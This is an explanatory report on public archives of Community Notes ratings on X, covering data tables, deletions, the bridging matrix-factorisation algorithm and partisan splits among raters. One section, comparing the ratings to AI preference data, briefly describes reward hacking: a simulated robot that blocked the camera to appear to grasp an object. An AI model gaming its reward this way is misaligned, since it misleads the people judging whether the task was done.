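# What large open datasets of crowd fact-check ratings reveal about rater disagreement

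## What do the public rating archives contain?

In crowd fact-checking, many ordinary people, rather than a few professionals, judge whether a claim is misleading or whether a correction to it helps. The largest programme is Community Notes, on the social network X (formerly Twitter). Twitter launched it in January 2021 as Birdwatch and renamed it in late 2022. Users write short corrections to posts, called notes, and other users rate them. X shows a note to everybody only if raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful, a selection rule that researchers call bridging. X also publishes the individual ratings, so anybody can study how individual raters disagree about a correction. AI developers face a related problem because they train their models on human judgements of which answers are better, and people disagree about those too.

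Raters disagreed, for example, about an October 2025 note on Henry Ford Health, a medical centre and research institute in Detroit. A documentary had alleged that the institute suppressed a draft study of vaccinated children because of its results. Henry Ford Health's *Fact-Check* (2025) replied that an internal review had found serious flaws in the draft's data and methods. The note summarised this reply in three short sentences and linked to it. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2025), a page on an independent site that preserves X's data, shows how three raters differed. On the evening of 13 October, one marked the note Not Helpful and ticked six reasons, including that it was incorrect, that it was biased and that its sources were irrelevant. Seven minutes later, another marked it Helpful and ticked good sources and unbiased language. The next morning, a third chose Somewhat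 Helpful, judging that the note addressed the claim and added important context but that its sources were missing or unreliable.

### How a rating comes about

To join the programme, a user needs an account that has been active for six months, a verified phone number and a clean record under X's rules. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps that follow. Newcomers can only rate notes. They gain points when their rating matches the note's eventual status, lose points when it does not, and can write notes once they have five points. To write a note, a user picks a post, classifies it as misleading or not misleading, and explains why in a short text, usually with a link.

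Raters answer yes, somewhat or no to whether a note is helpful, and can tick reasons from a list. Every note starts with the status "Needs More Ratings". It becomes public only after it has at least five ratings (*COMMUNITYNOTES*, 2025) and X's algorithm has moved it to "Currently Rated Helpful". The algorithm can also reject it as "Currently Rated Not Helpful". The algorithm estimates each rater's viewpoint from past ratings and gives little weight to approval from one side alone.

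Most notes never get a verdict. Mohammadi and colleagues found that 87.7% of notes written in the first four years still needed more ratings and 8.3% had Helpful status, which leaves about 4% that the algorithm had rejected. Verdicts can also change. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) followed 43,782 notes that X had displayed and found that 30.2% of them later disappeared.

X divides the archive into several tables, which a researcher can join through the ID of the note:

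- The notes table has the text, the time, the IDs of the writer and the post, the writer's classification of the post, and whether the writer cited sources they considered trustworthy.
- The ratings table has one row for each rating, with the rater's ID, the level of helpfulness and the reasons ticked.
- The status history lists the statuses that each note has had, and when.
- The enrolment table gives each contributor's standing in the programme. It also makes it possible to pick out the AI accounts that X now admits as writers, which produced 7.4% of notes between September 2025 and March 2026 according to R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026).
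- A further table lists users' requests for a note.

Birdwatch at first offered only two levels of helpfulness. In June 2021 a three-level column replaced the old yes-or-no columns, which are still in the file but are no longer filled in. The rater who found the Henry Ford note Helpful has a zero in the old "helpful" column, so anyone counting from that column would miss the approval.

### Size, mix and concentration

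The archive was small at first. Poynter (2021) reviewed 2,695 notes in February of its first year. Four years later, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) analysed 1.9 million notes with 135 million ratings in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) used the largest dataset so far in *Two Fault Lines*, downloading the files on 14 June 2026 and fitting their model to 212.9 million ratings.

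| Period or snapshot | Notes | Ratings | Raters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 2,695 | not given | not given | Poynter |
| November 2022 to July 2024 | 437,396 | 35.1 million | 583,285 | *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* |
| January 2021 to January 2025 | 1,614,743 | not given | not given | Mohammadi and colleagues |
| Up to March 2025 | 1.9 million | 135 million | not given | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
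| 14 June 2026 | 2,334,630 | 212.9 million | 1,067,909 | Andreou and Sirivianos |
| 5 July 2026 | 718,000 | 55.7 million | 531,000 | Andreou and Sirivianos |

These rows do not reliably show growth over time, because each team selected its data differently. Andreou and Sirivianos, for example, kept only notes with at least five ratings and raters with at least ten. Totals differ even for the same month. Fortune (2025) reported 1.76 million notes up to March 2025, about 140,000 fewer than Bouchaud and Ramaciotti.

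*Fact-check?* (2026) reports ratings of notes on posts whose accuracy other users had questioned, which are not a random sample of the archive. When the note called the post misleading, 50.0% of ratings were Helpful and 47.9% Not Helpful. When the note vouched for the post, the shares were 60.6% and 37.3%. In both cases only about 2% of ratings were for the middle option, so raters use the three-level scale almost as a yes-or-no question.

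A small group of people supplies most of these ratings. Andreou and Sirivianos put the Gini coefficient for ratings per rater at 0.718 in June 2026, where 0 means that everyone contributes equally and 1 means that one rater gives all the ratings. The most active 1% of raters gave 23.1% of the ratings, and the most active 10% gave 61.5%. Fewer than 11,000 people cast roughly 49 million ratings, or about 4,600 each. The true concentration is probably higher, since the figures leave out everyone with fewer than ten ratings. Andreou and Sirivianos worry that this core group may shape the algorithm's entire model of who disagrees with whom, and that it may not represent the wider community's views.

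Note-writing is just as lopsided. One apparently automated account wrote 33,186 of the notes that Mohammadi and colleagues collected, and all of its notes were warnings about cryptocurrency scams and impersonation.

### What the archives leave out

The files identify raters only by a pseudonymous code and have no field for party, profession or education. Researchers who report that left-wing and right-wing raters split over a note have either inferred those labels from the ratings or taken them from another source. Andreou and Sirivianos acknowledge that they have no direct measure of anybody's ideology or trust in institutions. Another option is to ask raters for more data, as in a Princeton University study where contributors upload their own X data, including their past ratings, the accounts they follow and the posts they have liked. This produces much richer records, but only for people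 willing to share them.

A second gap, which is harder to repair, is that the ratings table omits notes that a rater saw but did not rate. The June 2026 data has about 2.5 trillion possible pairs of a rater and a note, and fewer than one in 11,000 of them has a rating. An empty pair may mean that the rater never saw the note, or that they read it and did not care enough to rate it. People choose what to rate, and those who feel strongly about a subject presumably rate notes about it more often. If 48% of a note's ratings are Not Helpful, that therefore does not mean that it failed to persuade 48% of the public, or even 48% of the people who read it.

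Contributors also concentrate on a few posts. Donald Trump's August 2023 post of his police mugshot attracted 90 notes, more than any other post in Mohammadi and colleagues' data. None had reached Helpful status when the researchers wrote their paper.

In ordinary annotation, a researcher picks the items and assigns each one to a fixed number of people, so nobody can skip the dull or infuriating ones. Mohammadi and colleagues did this on a small scale when they sorted notes by topic, with three of their four annotators labelling each note. With 60 topics to choose from, all three agreed on only 17.9% of the notes. After the team merged overlapping topics and cut the list to 42, all three agreed on 28.7%. Because the design was fixed, the team could trace part of the disagreement to the list of topics rather than to the annotators, an inference that self-selected ratings rarely support so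 clearly.

The archives also don't record whether a note is true. Raters mark whether they find a note helpful, and the note's status shows whether the algorithm found enough agreement across viewpoints. A tick for "incorrect" is the rater's opinion. To find out whether raters reward accuracy, researchers need verdicts on the notes from another source.

### Deletions and the shrinking release

The archive is an incomplete record of the ratings people gave. An early version of the data guide, from Birdwatch, sets out the retention rule. X aims to release a new cumulative snapshot every day, covering notes and ratings that are at least 48 hours old. Later snapshots omit deleted notes and ratings, although the status history keeps a deleted note's ID, dates and statuses. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that when a user deletes a post, all of its notes and ratings disappear too.

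This last rule probably biases the archive. Mohammadi and colleagues cite research showing that authors are more likely to delete posts that carry a published note. If so, the ratings table loses ratings of published notes at a higher rate than ratings of unpublished ones. Researchers can use the status history to correct a count of published notes, but not to recover the lost ratings.

Old snapshots are also hard to find. Pettis (2023) observed in *Who Watches the Birdwatchers?* that only about the past week's files stayed at their public addresses, and built the Birdwatch Archive to save copies. The online tracker *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author* warns that X shares the data late and sometimes inconsistently.

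The release shrank in the summer of 2026. Andreou and Sirivianos got 212.9 million usable ratings from the 14 June snapshot, but only 55.7 million from the 5 July snapshot using the same filter. The number of notes fell by more than two thirds and the number of raters by half. A cumulative file should grow, and users are unlikely to have deleted some 157 million ratings in three weeks. Andreou and Sirivianos do not give a cause.

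Nobody can rerun the full June analysis from the files that X offered in July, and only people who saved a copy of the June files can check the June figures on concentration. The June ratings became unavailable before Andreou and Sirivianos had finished comparing versions of their model, so they did the full comparison on the July file. The part they had completed on the June ratings showed the same pattern, which gives some support to the result. But the July file is smaller and has fewer ratings per rater, about 105 on average against 199 in June, so any estimate of an individual's viewpoint rests on less data.

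Independent copies have become more valuable as a result. Mohammadi and colleagues have deposited a curated dataset covering January 2021 to January 2025. For each English-language note, it gives the topic and the links cited. It also contains 49 monthly networks that show how often each contributor rated another's notes helpful, somewhat helpful or unhelpful. The dataset keeps the original contributor and note IDs, so researchers can join it to any of X's files they have kept.

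### Other collections of crowd judgements

Cofacts, a volunteer project in Taiwan, lets people forward suspicious messages from the chat app LINE to a chatbot. Volunteers write replies, other users mark the replies as useful or not, and the project publishes the results as open data. As on X, these raters choose what they judge. CREDBANK, which Tanushree Mitra and Eric Gilbert released in 2015, is closer to ordinary annotation. They grouped tweets into about a thousand news events and had 30 paid people rate the credibility of each event on a five-point scale. This removes self-selection, but the ratings still record what people believed rather than what was true.

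Laboratory studies can supply more of the missing information, because the experimenter can ask participants about their politics and have professional fact-checkers judge the same items. But these studies cover only hundreds of items, while X has millions.

Fortune reported that Meta and TikTok have both adopted the Community Notes model, but the large rating studies described here all used X's files.

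### Why the ratings resemble AI training data

Preference-based training is a way of improving an AI model with human judgements of its output. In the usual version, developers show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score r, and a standard formula turns two scores into the probability that a person will prefer answer A to answer B:

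P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A and B have equal scores, the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as A's score rises further above B's. Once the reward model predicts human choices well enough, it replaces the people, and the developers adjust the original model until its answers score highly.

The score measures approval, which is an imperfect stand-in for quality. Reward hacking means raising the score without achieving what it was meant to measure. OpenAI described a simple case in 2017. People watched a simulated robot and judged whether it had grasped an object, and the robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

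A row in X's ratings table records much the same things as a row of preference data: a person, a piece of text and whether the person approved of it, but not whether the text is true. The formats differ, since X's raters judge one note at a time and choose which notes to rate. But X's table also gives every rater a lasting ID, so a researcher can follow one person's judgements across thousands of notes and check whether their disagreement with others has a pattern. Averaging the ratings loses that pattern. Andreou and Sirivianos code Helpful as 1, Somewhat Helpful as 0.5 and Not Helpful as 0. On that scale, the three ratings of the Henry Ford note average 0.5, the same as if all three people had rated it Somewhat Helpful.

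## How can a rater's viewpoint be separated from a note's quality?

An average also depends on who rates the note, so a note can score higher or lower than its quality warrants depending on whether its raters share the writer's politics. Birdwatch nevertheless began by measuring only approval. Poynter reported that a note at first needed only three ratings and a score of 0.5, and that on 17 February 2021 Twitter raised the requirements to five ratings and a score of 0.84. Only 126 of the nearly 2,700 notes in the database met the new standard. But a stricter cutoff doesn't remove the political bias, because a like-minded group that can push a note to 50% approval can probably push it to 84% too.

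*Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes the method Twitter adopted in place of this rule. It uses matrix factorisation, which explains a sparse table of ratings by a few estimated numbers for each rater and each item. Recommender systems use the same technique to show people things that match their tastes. Birdwatch estimates raters' tastes in order to discount them, so a note's score is the approval that remains after the model adjusts for who gave it.

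### The parts of a rating

The model predicts the rating that a particular person will give a particular note:

predicted rating = global mean + rater leniency + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

- The global mean is the general level of approval across all raters and notes.
- Rater leniency is a person's tendency to rate notes helpful, whatever the note. If somebody marks almost everything Helpful, one more Helpful from them is weak evidence that a note is good.
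- The note intercept is the part of a note's approval that neither leniency nor viewpoint explains. X uses it as the note's helpfulness score.
- The two factors are positions on an axis of disagreement. If the rater and the note are on the same side of zero, their product is positive and raises the prediction. If they are on opposite sides, it lowers the prediction.

X's model uses the same 1, 0.5 and 0 coding as the Henry Ford average. The formal description by Wojcik and colleagues uses only 0 and 1, although their data already included some "somewhat helpful" ratings.

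The model's input doesn't include raters' beliefs. In Andreou and Sirivianos's version, the factors start as small random numbers, and the computer adjusts them over 300 passes through the data. Raters who rate the same notes similarly end up close together on the axis.

### A worked example

Suppose the global mean is 0.5 and every rater has zero leniency. Ten people rate two notes. Eight of them have a factor of +0.7 and two have a factor of −0.7.

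| | Note X | Note Y |
|---|---|---|
| Note intercept | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Note factor | 0.5 | 0 |
| Predicted rating from the eight raters at +0.7 | 0.5 + 0.05 + 0.35 = 0.90 | 0.5 + 0.20 = 0.70 |
| Predicted rating from the two raters at −0.7 | 0.5 + 0.05 − 0.35 = 0.20 | 0.5 + 0.20 = 0.70 |
| Average over all ten | 0.76 | 0.70 |

Note X has the higher average, but only because its supporters outnumber its opponents four to one. With five raters from each camp, its average would fall to 0.55, while Note Y's would stay at 0.70. Note X has the higher average only if its supporters make up more than about 71% of the raters. The intercepts don't depend on this mix of raters, so ranking by intercept puts Note Y first.

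In practice, the model has to estimate the intercepts and factors from the ratings in the archive. If only one camp has rated a note, those ratings alone can't show whether the camp liked the note because it was good or because it supported their side.

### How the penalties settle the question

The computer looks for the set of numbers that makes the following total as small as possible:

sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (sum of squared intercepts) + 0.03 × (sum of squared factors)

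The first part measures the prediction errors and squares them, so a large error adds far more to the total than a small one. A prediction of 0.9 adds 0.01 if the rating is 1 and 0.81 if the rating is 0. The other two parts are penalties that pull the estimates towards zero. Here "intercepts" includes the global mean, the raters' leniency and the note intercepts.

Wojcik and colleagues needed penalties because they had little data, with a median of four ratings per note and eight per rater. Without the penalties, the model would produce large estimates from only a few ratings. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that each penalty is equivalent to assuming that the number it applies to is probably close to zero, and giving up that assumption only as evidence accumulates.

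The method favours bridging notes because it penalises intercepts five times as heavily as factors. The model therefore explains approval by viewpoint wherever possible. Wojcik and colleagues chose this weighting because they were more worried about publishing poor notes than about missing good ones.

A small calculation shows how strong the effect is. It sets the global mean to 0.5 and leniency to zero, and treats the raters' factors as known. If five raters with a factor of +0.7 all rate a note Helpful, the best fit gives the note an intercept of only 0.14 and a factor of 0.50. The model attributes most of their approval to their shared viewpoint. If one of the five is replaced by a rater at −0.7 who also chooses Helpful, the intercept rises to 0.48, because viewpoint can no longer explain the approval.

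With both penalties at 0.15, the note that only one camp had rated would score 0.33 rather than 0.14, bringing it much closer to publication with the same ratings. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti therefore describe the strength of the penalties as one of the design choices by which X determines how much divisive content stays without a verdict.

### Why few ratings mean a lower score

The penalty also holds back notes that have few ratings. Goyal and colleagues show this with a formula for the note intercept, which holds if the other estimates stay fixed:

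note intercept = sum of adjusted ratings / (number of ratings + penalty)

An adjusted rating is what remains of a rating after subtracting the global mean, the rater's leniency and the effect of viewpoint. Without the penalty, the intercept would be the average of a note's adjusted ratings. The penalty is added to the number of ratings when calculating that average, which lowers the intercept of a well-rated note, but by less as ratings accumulate. If the adjusted ratings average 0.41 and the penalty is 0.15, the intercept is 0.398 after five ratings and 0.409 after fifty. A note that needs 0.40 would therefore fail with five ratings and pass with fifty, even with the same average adjusted rating.

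At this penalty the reduction is only about 3% even with five ratings, so it changes the outcome only in borderline cases. A lopsided set of raters can cause a much larger drop, such as the fall from 0.48 to 0.14, and a note with few ratings is more likely to have a lopsided set by chance.

Raters' factors are also pulled towards zero, so the model treats newcomers as neutral until they have rated enough notes to reveal a position. Goyal and colleagues call this both a strength and a vulnerability. It keeps the estimates stable, but approval from an apparently neutral rater counts almost entirely towards the note's score. If the five raters in the calculation above were all partisans whose factors the model still put at zero, the intercept would be 0.49 instead of 0.14. X reduces this risk, but doesn't remove it, by leaving out raters with fewer than ten ratings when it first estimates viewpoints.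 Goyal and colleagues propose also estimating how well each rater's ratings track note quality.

### From score to status

The 2022 algorithm fitted the model twice. After the first fit, it gave notes a provisional status and dropped raters whose judgements matched these statuses less than 66% of the time. This test counted only the first five ratings of a note, and only if they came within 48 hours, so that raters could not score well by copying a result they had already seen. Raters who had written notes also needed a good record as writers. These filters removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings before the second fit.

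This filter protects the scores from careless and malicious raters, but it also makes the final scores rely on people who mostly agreed with the first round. It does not distinguish raters who were honestly in the minority from those who clicked at random.

Papers give different thresholds for the final status because X has changed them. The table compares the thresholds in the 2022 paper with the default settings of the base model in a later version of X's public code.

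| Rule | 2022 paper | Later version of X's code |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Intercept of at least 0.40 | At least 0.40, or 0.50 if critics repeatedly tick the same reasons |
| Limit on the note factor of a Helpful note | None | Between −0.5 and +0.5 |
| Not Helpful | Intercept of −0.08 or lower | −0.05 minus 0.8 times the size of the note factor, or lower |

In both versions, notes between the two thresholds need more ratings. The later code makes divisive notes harder to reject as well as harder to publish. For example, a note with a factor of 0.5 becomes Not Helpful only if its intercept is −0.45 or below. It also lets published notes keep their status until they fall more than 0.01 below the threshold, which gives them some protection against small changes.

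By either standard, both notes in the worked example would still need more ratings. Note Y ranks higher, but its intercept of 0.20 is only half of 0.40. With a global mean of 0.5, a note reaches 0.40 only if the model predicts a rating of 0.90 from a neutral rater of average leniency.

### How Twitter tested the method

Wojcik and colleagues, who all worked at Twitter, tested the method on users who were not Birdwatch contributors. They showed each person a tweet that contributors had annotated, randomly chose who would also see the note, and asked whether people agreed with the tweet's main claim. Another group saw both the tweet and the note and judged how helpful the note was.

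A December 2021 survey of 7,387 people covered 38 notes. Notes that met the old 84% rule made people 22% less likely to agree with the tweet, which was no better than the result across all 38 notes. Notes selected by matrix factorisation made them 41% less likely to agree. People also found these notes more helpful than those chosen by the simpler methods, by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans.

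The 41% figure is probably too high. The team used this survey to choose among eight algorithms, with notes drawn from each one's top picks, and the best score in such a comparison is often partly luck. In April 2022 they ran a new survey with 15,935 people and 46 notes, and the effect was 26%. Part of the drop may have occurred because the new survey accepted notes with lower scores than publication required. The new survey also didn't include a comparison with the 84% rule, so the evidence that matrix factorisation beats a supermajority comes from one survey with 38 notes.

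Nearly 80% of Democrats and about half of Republicans found the selected notes somewhat or extremely helpful. The notes reduced agreement with the tweets in both parties, and the size of the reduction showed no statistically significant difference between the parties.

The result also depends on the question people were asked. When the researchers asked whether the tweet was accurate, rather than whether people agreed with its claim, the notes had no significant effect. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that some people call a tweet accurate even though they accept that its claim is false, because they think it expresses a larger truth.

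Twitter then ran an experiment on the live site, where people who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the posts. The experiment compared showing notes with showing none, so it is evidence that notes change behaviour, but not that this way of choosing them is better than another.

### Can outsiders reproduce X's decisions?

Because X also publishes the algorithm's code, researchers can fit the model themselves and check whether their note intercepts match X's verdicts. They usually report the match as an AUC. For published notes, this is the probability that a randomly chosen one has a higher intercept than a randomly chosen note from the comparison group. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

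| Refit | Notes compared | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | Helpful against the rest | 0.92 |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | Not Helpful against the rest | 0.97 |
| Andreou and Sirivianos | Helpful against Not Helpful | 0.993 |
| Andreou and Sirivianos | Helpful against all other statuses | 0.880 |

The 0.993 looks best because it comes from the easiest comparison, which leaves out notes that still need more ratings. Those notes are the great majority, and many of them came close to publication. The 0.92 and 0.880 figures measure roughly the same thing, and both show a good match, though a weaker one than 0.993 suggests.

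Andreou and Sirivianos also tried the note factor alone and got an AUC of 0.44, slightly worse than guessing. They expected this, since the side a note leans towards should not decide whether X publishes it. They ran these checks on an earlier, smaller fit than the one behind their main results, so the checks support their procedure more than any particular number in the later fit.

An exact match with X's results is unlikely because X has added further models for particular topics and groups of raters, along with filters based on the reasons that raters tick. Andreou and Sirivianos's intercepts are also on a different scale from X's, so the researchers compare each note's intercept with those of other notes instead of applying the 0.40 threshold. Their refit recovers the order of the notes fairly well, but it can't predict exactly which notes X will publish. Even a close match would show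 only that the researchers had rebuilt X's scoring, not that the scoring picks the right notes.

### Approval is not accuracy

Goyal and colleagues call the note intercept "note quality", but it measures only approval that raters' viewpoints and leniency don't explain. Treating it as a sign of accuracy requires assuming that people who usually disagree are unlikely to make the same mistake. That assumption is often reasonable. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite independent research in which the notes that X displayed largely agreed with professional fact-checkers.

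The assumption is of little help in judging the notes that X doesn't display. If one camp rejects an accurate note because it dislikes the conclusion, the model attributes the other camp's approval to viewpoint, and the intercept stays low. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 39.0% of notes about scams in the United States reached Helpful status, compared with 5.5% of those about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. Nobody checked how many of the unpublished notes were accurate, and some of the gap may exist because notes on the harder subject were worse. But one would expect a gap this wide from a system that, in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's words, relies on "consensus rather than factuality".

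An inaccurate note can also score well if both camps share its error, or if few raters know much about its subject. Li, De and colleagues (2025), three of whom work on Community Notes at X, warn in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* that polished but misleading notes could pass if helpfulness ratings don't track accuracy closely. Twitter's surveys could not rule this out, because they measured whether a note changed people's minds, and a persuasive falsehood can do that too.

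The direction of the viewpoint axis is arbitrary. If every factor in the worked example changed sign, the eight raters would be at −0.7 and Note X at −0.5, but each rater's factor multiplied by the note's would still be 0.35. A positive factor therefore can't be read as left or right until somebody checks. Only the penalties fix the scale of the factors, since doubling every rater's factor and halving every note's would leave all the predictions unchanged.

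The calculation finds the single axis that best accounts for which raters agree with each other. Nothing in it refers to politics, and with other raters the axis might have reflected something else. Wojcik and colleagues used one axis because a second barely improved predictions in their small dataset, but Andreou and Sirivianos later found a useful second axis in the much larger archive.

Researchers need outside information to tell what the axis represents. Because the raters are pseudonymous, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti instead estimated the politics of the accounts whose posts the notes were about, based on which members of parliament those accounts followed. They then compared these estimates with the note factors. In all 13 countries they studied, the axis lined up with the main political divide.

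## How far do raters split along party lines?

In *Birds of a feather don't fact-check each other*, Allen, Martel and Rand (2022) looked for a party divide in about 5,000 notes from the Birdwatch pilot. Early contributors worked under their Twitter usernames, so the researchers could infer each person's party from the accounts they followed. Contributors were more likely to write critical notes about posts by supporters of the other party. They were also more likely to rate a note unhelpful if someone from the other party had written it. In both cases, the partisanship of the people involved predicted the judgement far better than the content of the post or note did.

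Raters may still have considered accuracy even though content features predicted their ratings only weakly, because those features capture a text's wording and topic, not whether its claim is true. Allen and colleagues did not conclude that Birdwatch was useless for finding misleading posts.

People use "partisan bias" for three different things:

- **Selective challenging.** Contributors write notes about the other side's posts and leave their own side's alone. Every one of those notes could still be accurate.
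- **Split judgement.** Raters from different parties judge the same note differently.
- **Unequal accuracy.** One party's supporters post more misleading material, and raters judge it correctly. The totals are lopsided although no rater is biased.

Allen and colleagues found signs that raters challenge posts selectively and that their judgements split along party lines. Martel (2024), one of the three researchers, warns that selective challenging is a particular risk in voluntary programmes, where partisans can target posts for their politics rather than for inaccuracy.

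### Inferring politics from follower lists

Outsiders can't repeat the pilot study on the full archive because its raters are pseudonymous, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti placed the posts' authors on a political scale instead. They began with the followers of members of parliament in 23 countries. They kept accounts that followed at least three members and had at least 25 followers themselves, and then used a technique called correspondence analysis to place users and politicians on one map. The technique approximates this model:

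P(user follows politician) = logistic(user's activity + politician's popularity − scale × distance²)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. Activity and popularity account for people who follow many politicians and politicians who have many followers. The remaining variation in who follows whom depends on distance, so people who follow the same politicians end up close together.

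Like X's viewpoint axis, the map has no built-in left or right, because flipping or rotating it leaves every probability unchanged. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti interpreted it using the Global Party Survey, in which experts score political parties. They matched the average position of each party's members to the party's scores on two scales, left–right and "Anti-Elite", which measures criticism of elites and institutions. As a check, they had a language model pick out users whose profiles identified them as left or right, and the left–right scale separated the two groups. The order was reversed in Poland, which they attributed to right-wing parties there favouring some left-wing economic policies. The reversal doesn't affect their results, which depend on whether two axes line up, regardless of which way they point.

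The final comparison covers the 13 countries where at least a thousand accounts with a known position had received notes. The American sample is by far the largest, with 14,582 accounts and 166,951 notes.

### How closely the axis follows party

Among notes on posts by members of the US Congress, 95.0% of those on Republicans' posts had a negative factor and 94.6% of those on Democrats' posts had a positive one. Raters with negative factors tended to find notes helpful under right-leaning accounts and unhelpful under left-leaning ones, and raters with positive factors did the reverse.

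The match is weaker for the wider set of accounts. Left–right position predicts whether an American account's notes are mostly positive or mostly negative with an AUC of 0.822, meaning that an account with mostly positive notes is further left than one with mostly negative notes about 82% of the time.

These figures give the direction of the split but not its size. A note with a factor of −0.01 counts the same as one with a factor of −0.8, so the 95% figure doesn't mean that 95% of notes on Republicans' posts divided raters sharply.

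Two further checks use information that is not given to the model. Contributors with negative rater factors write their notes mainly on posts from right-leaning accounts, as one would expect if they were on the left. The news outlets that contributors cite follow the same pattern. Across 109 American outlets, the average rater factor of the contributors citing an outlet had a correlation of 0.744 with the outlet's political slant, as rated by Ad Fontes Media. Because the links are in X's own files, the outlet check doesn't depend on which posts are still online.

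*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* has more direct evidence of split judgement because it compares ratings of notes that X had already displayed. It divides raters into those with similar and those with dissimilar viewpoints. Similar raters leaned towards approval whether a note cited left-leaning, neutral or right-leaning websites, while dissimilar raters leaned slightly against notes that cited left-leaning sites. When the researchers reran the selection algorithm without the dissimilar raters, estimated helpfulness rose most for the notes that later disappeared.

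The split in the archive is probably wider than among X's users in general. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reports that raters' political leanings become more polarised as their activity increases, and a small group of very active raters supplies most of the ratings. The study infers those leanings from how they rate, so this doesn't show whether the most active raters also hold stronger political beliefs.

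### Left and right, or trust in elites?

The table shows how well an account's position on each scale predicts the usual sign of its notes. The "main divide" is the direction on the map that best explains which politicians people follow in that country.

| Country | Main divide | Left–right | Anti-Elite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 0.863 | 0.682 | 0.860 |
| Australia | 0.825 | 0.809 | 0.806 |
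| Brazil | 0.831 | 0.726 | 0.552 |
| Canada | 0.836 | 0.839 | 0.832 |
| France | 0.775 | 0.787 | 0.589 |
| Germany | 0.840 | 0.817 | 0.772 |
| Israel | 0.729 | 0.624 | 0.719 |
| Japan | 0.731 | 0.760 | 0.715 |
| Mexico | 0.818 | 0.758 | 0.814 |
| Poland | 0.850 | 0.838 | 0.846 |
| Spain | 0.842 | 0.850 | 0.787 |
| United Kingdom | 0.780 | 0.793 | 0.735 |
| United States | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.822 |

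The clearest contrast is between France and Argentina. In France, left–right position predicts the sign well, and attitudes to elites predict it only a little better than chance. In Argentina, attitudes to elites predict it much better than left–right position does. Neither scale does as well as the main divide in Brazil, and the two together reach only 0.767, so raters there seem to disagree partly about something neither scale measures.

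In Canada, Australia and Poland, the two scales predict about equally well, so the comparison can't show which one matters to raters. All three figures in the American row are identical, probably because the United States has only two main parties. With two parties to anchor the map, any scale that separates them sorts users in the same order. The result is not evidence that Americans split over left and right rather than over trust in institutions. Answering that question requires a second axis in the ratings themselves.

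A positive factor is associated with notes on left-leaning accounts in all 13 countries, although the sign could have differed between countries. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute this consistency to raters who judge notes from several countries. For example, 59.6% of people who had rated a Japanese note had also rated an American one. X's model fits all these ratings together, so the shared raters link the national axes.

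A single axis can also miss the division that matters most. In *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, urges extreme caution in countries where no single axis describes the divisions behind political violence. Majority groups there who disagree about politics might agree on a misleading note about a minority, and the algorithm would treat their agreement as bridging.

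### Why do more published notes correct Republicans?

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, counted the notes marking posts by each party's supporters as misleading. They used English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024. They assigned each post's author to a party using two methods based on social connections and a language model's classification of the author's posts, and required at least two of the three to agree. This left 218,382 notes.

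| | Democrats' posts | Republicans' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of proposed notes | 39.95% | 60.05% |
| Proposed notes that X published | 6.78% | 10.41% |
| Share of published notes | 30.21% | 69.79% |

Published notes on Republicans' posts outnumbered those on Democrats' posts by 2.3 to 1, because contributors proposed 1.5 times as many notes on Republicans' posts and X published those notes at 1.5 times the rate. After adjustment for the post's topic and its author's verification, followers and posting volume, the odds of publication were still 63% higher for a note on a Republican's post.

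The overall ratio depends on how researchers assign people to parties. It was 1.7 with one connection-based method alone and 2.1 with the other.

Notes about Republicans made up 60% of proposed notes and 70% of published ones. If most contributors were Democrats, they might propose more notes about Republicans, but bridging requires agreement from both sides, so it should reduce that imbalance among published notes. Because the imbalance grew, Renault and colleagues conclude that the mix of contributors can't explain the result.

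That argument handles an imbalance in the number of raters on each side well, but it is weaker if the two sides rate differently. A note on a Republican's post generally needs some approval from right-leaning raters. If they were more willing than left-leaning raters to accept corrections of their own side, more notes on Republicans' posts would pass even if both parties misled equally often. The counts of published notes can't rule this out.

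Renault and colleagues also checked whether Republicans simply post more. In a random sample of 474,394 English posts containing the word "the", Democrats posted more than Republicans, even after Elon Musk bought the site. But contributors don't pick posts at random. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that notes on posts with more likes tend to get more ratings, so each party's share of widely seen posts may matter more than its share of all posts.

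Renault and colleagues favour the explanation that Republicans and Democrats post misleading content at different rates, and research outside Community Notes supports it. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* found that untrustworthy websites made up 5.9% of Republican politicians' links in 2016–2018 and 11.3% in 2020–2022, while the Democrats' share was below 1% in both periods. However, the study relies on somebody's ratings of websites, the kind of judgement Renault and colleagues wanted to avoid, and politicians may not behave like other users.

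In *Request a Note*, Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied 98,685 posts for which at least five users had requested a note, and used the language model GPT-4.1 to estimate how misleading each post was. Posts with higher scores were more likely to get a note, and so were posts by Republicans. Because the sample includes posts that contributors left alone despite the requests, researchers can compare them with the posts contributors chose. The design's weakness is that it relies on the model's estimates instead of verified verdicts.

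Deleted posts can bias comparisons between the parties, because researchers can infer an author's politics only if the post is still online. A University of Rochester article reports that users were 32% more likely to delete a post if it had a public note than if only contributors could see its notes. If Democrats delete corrected posts more often than Republicans do, a later count will make Democrats look more accurate than they were.

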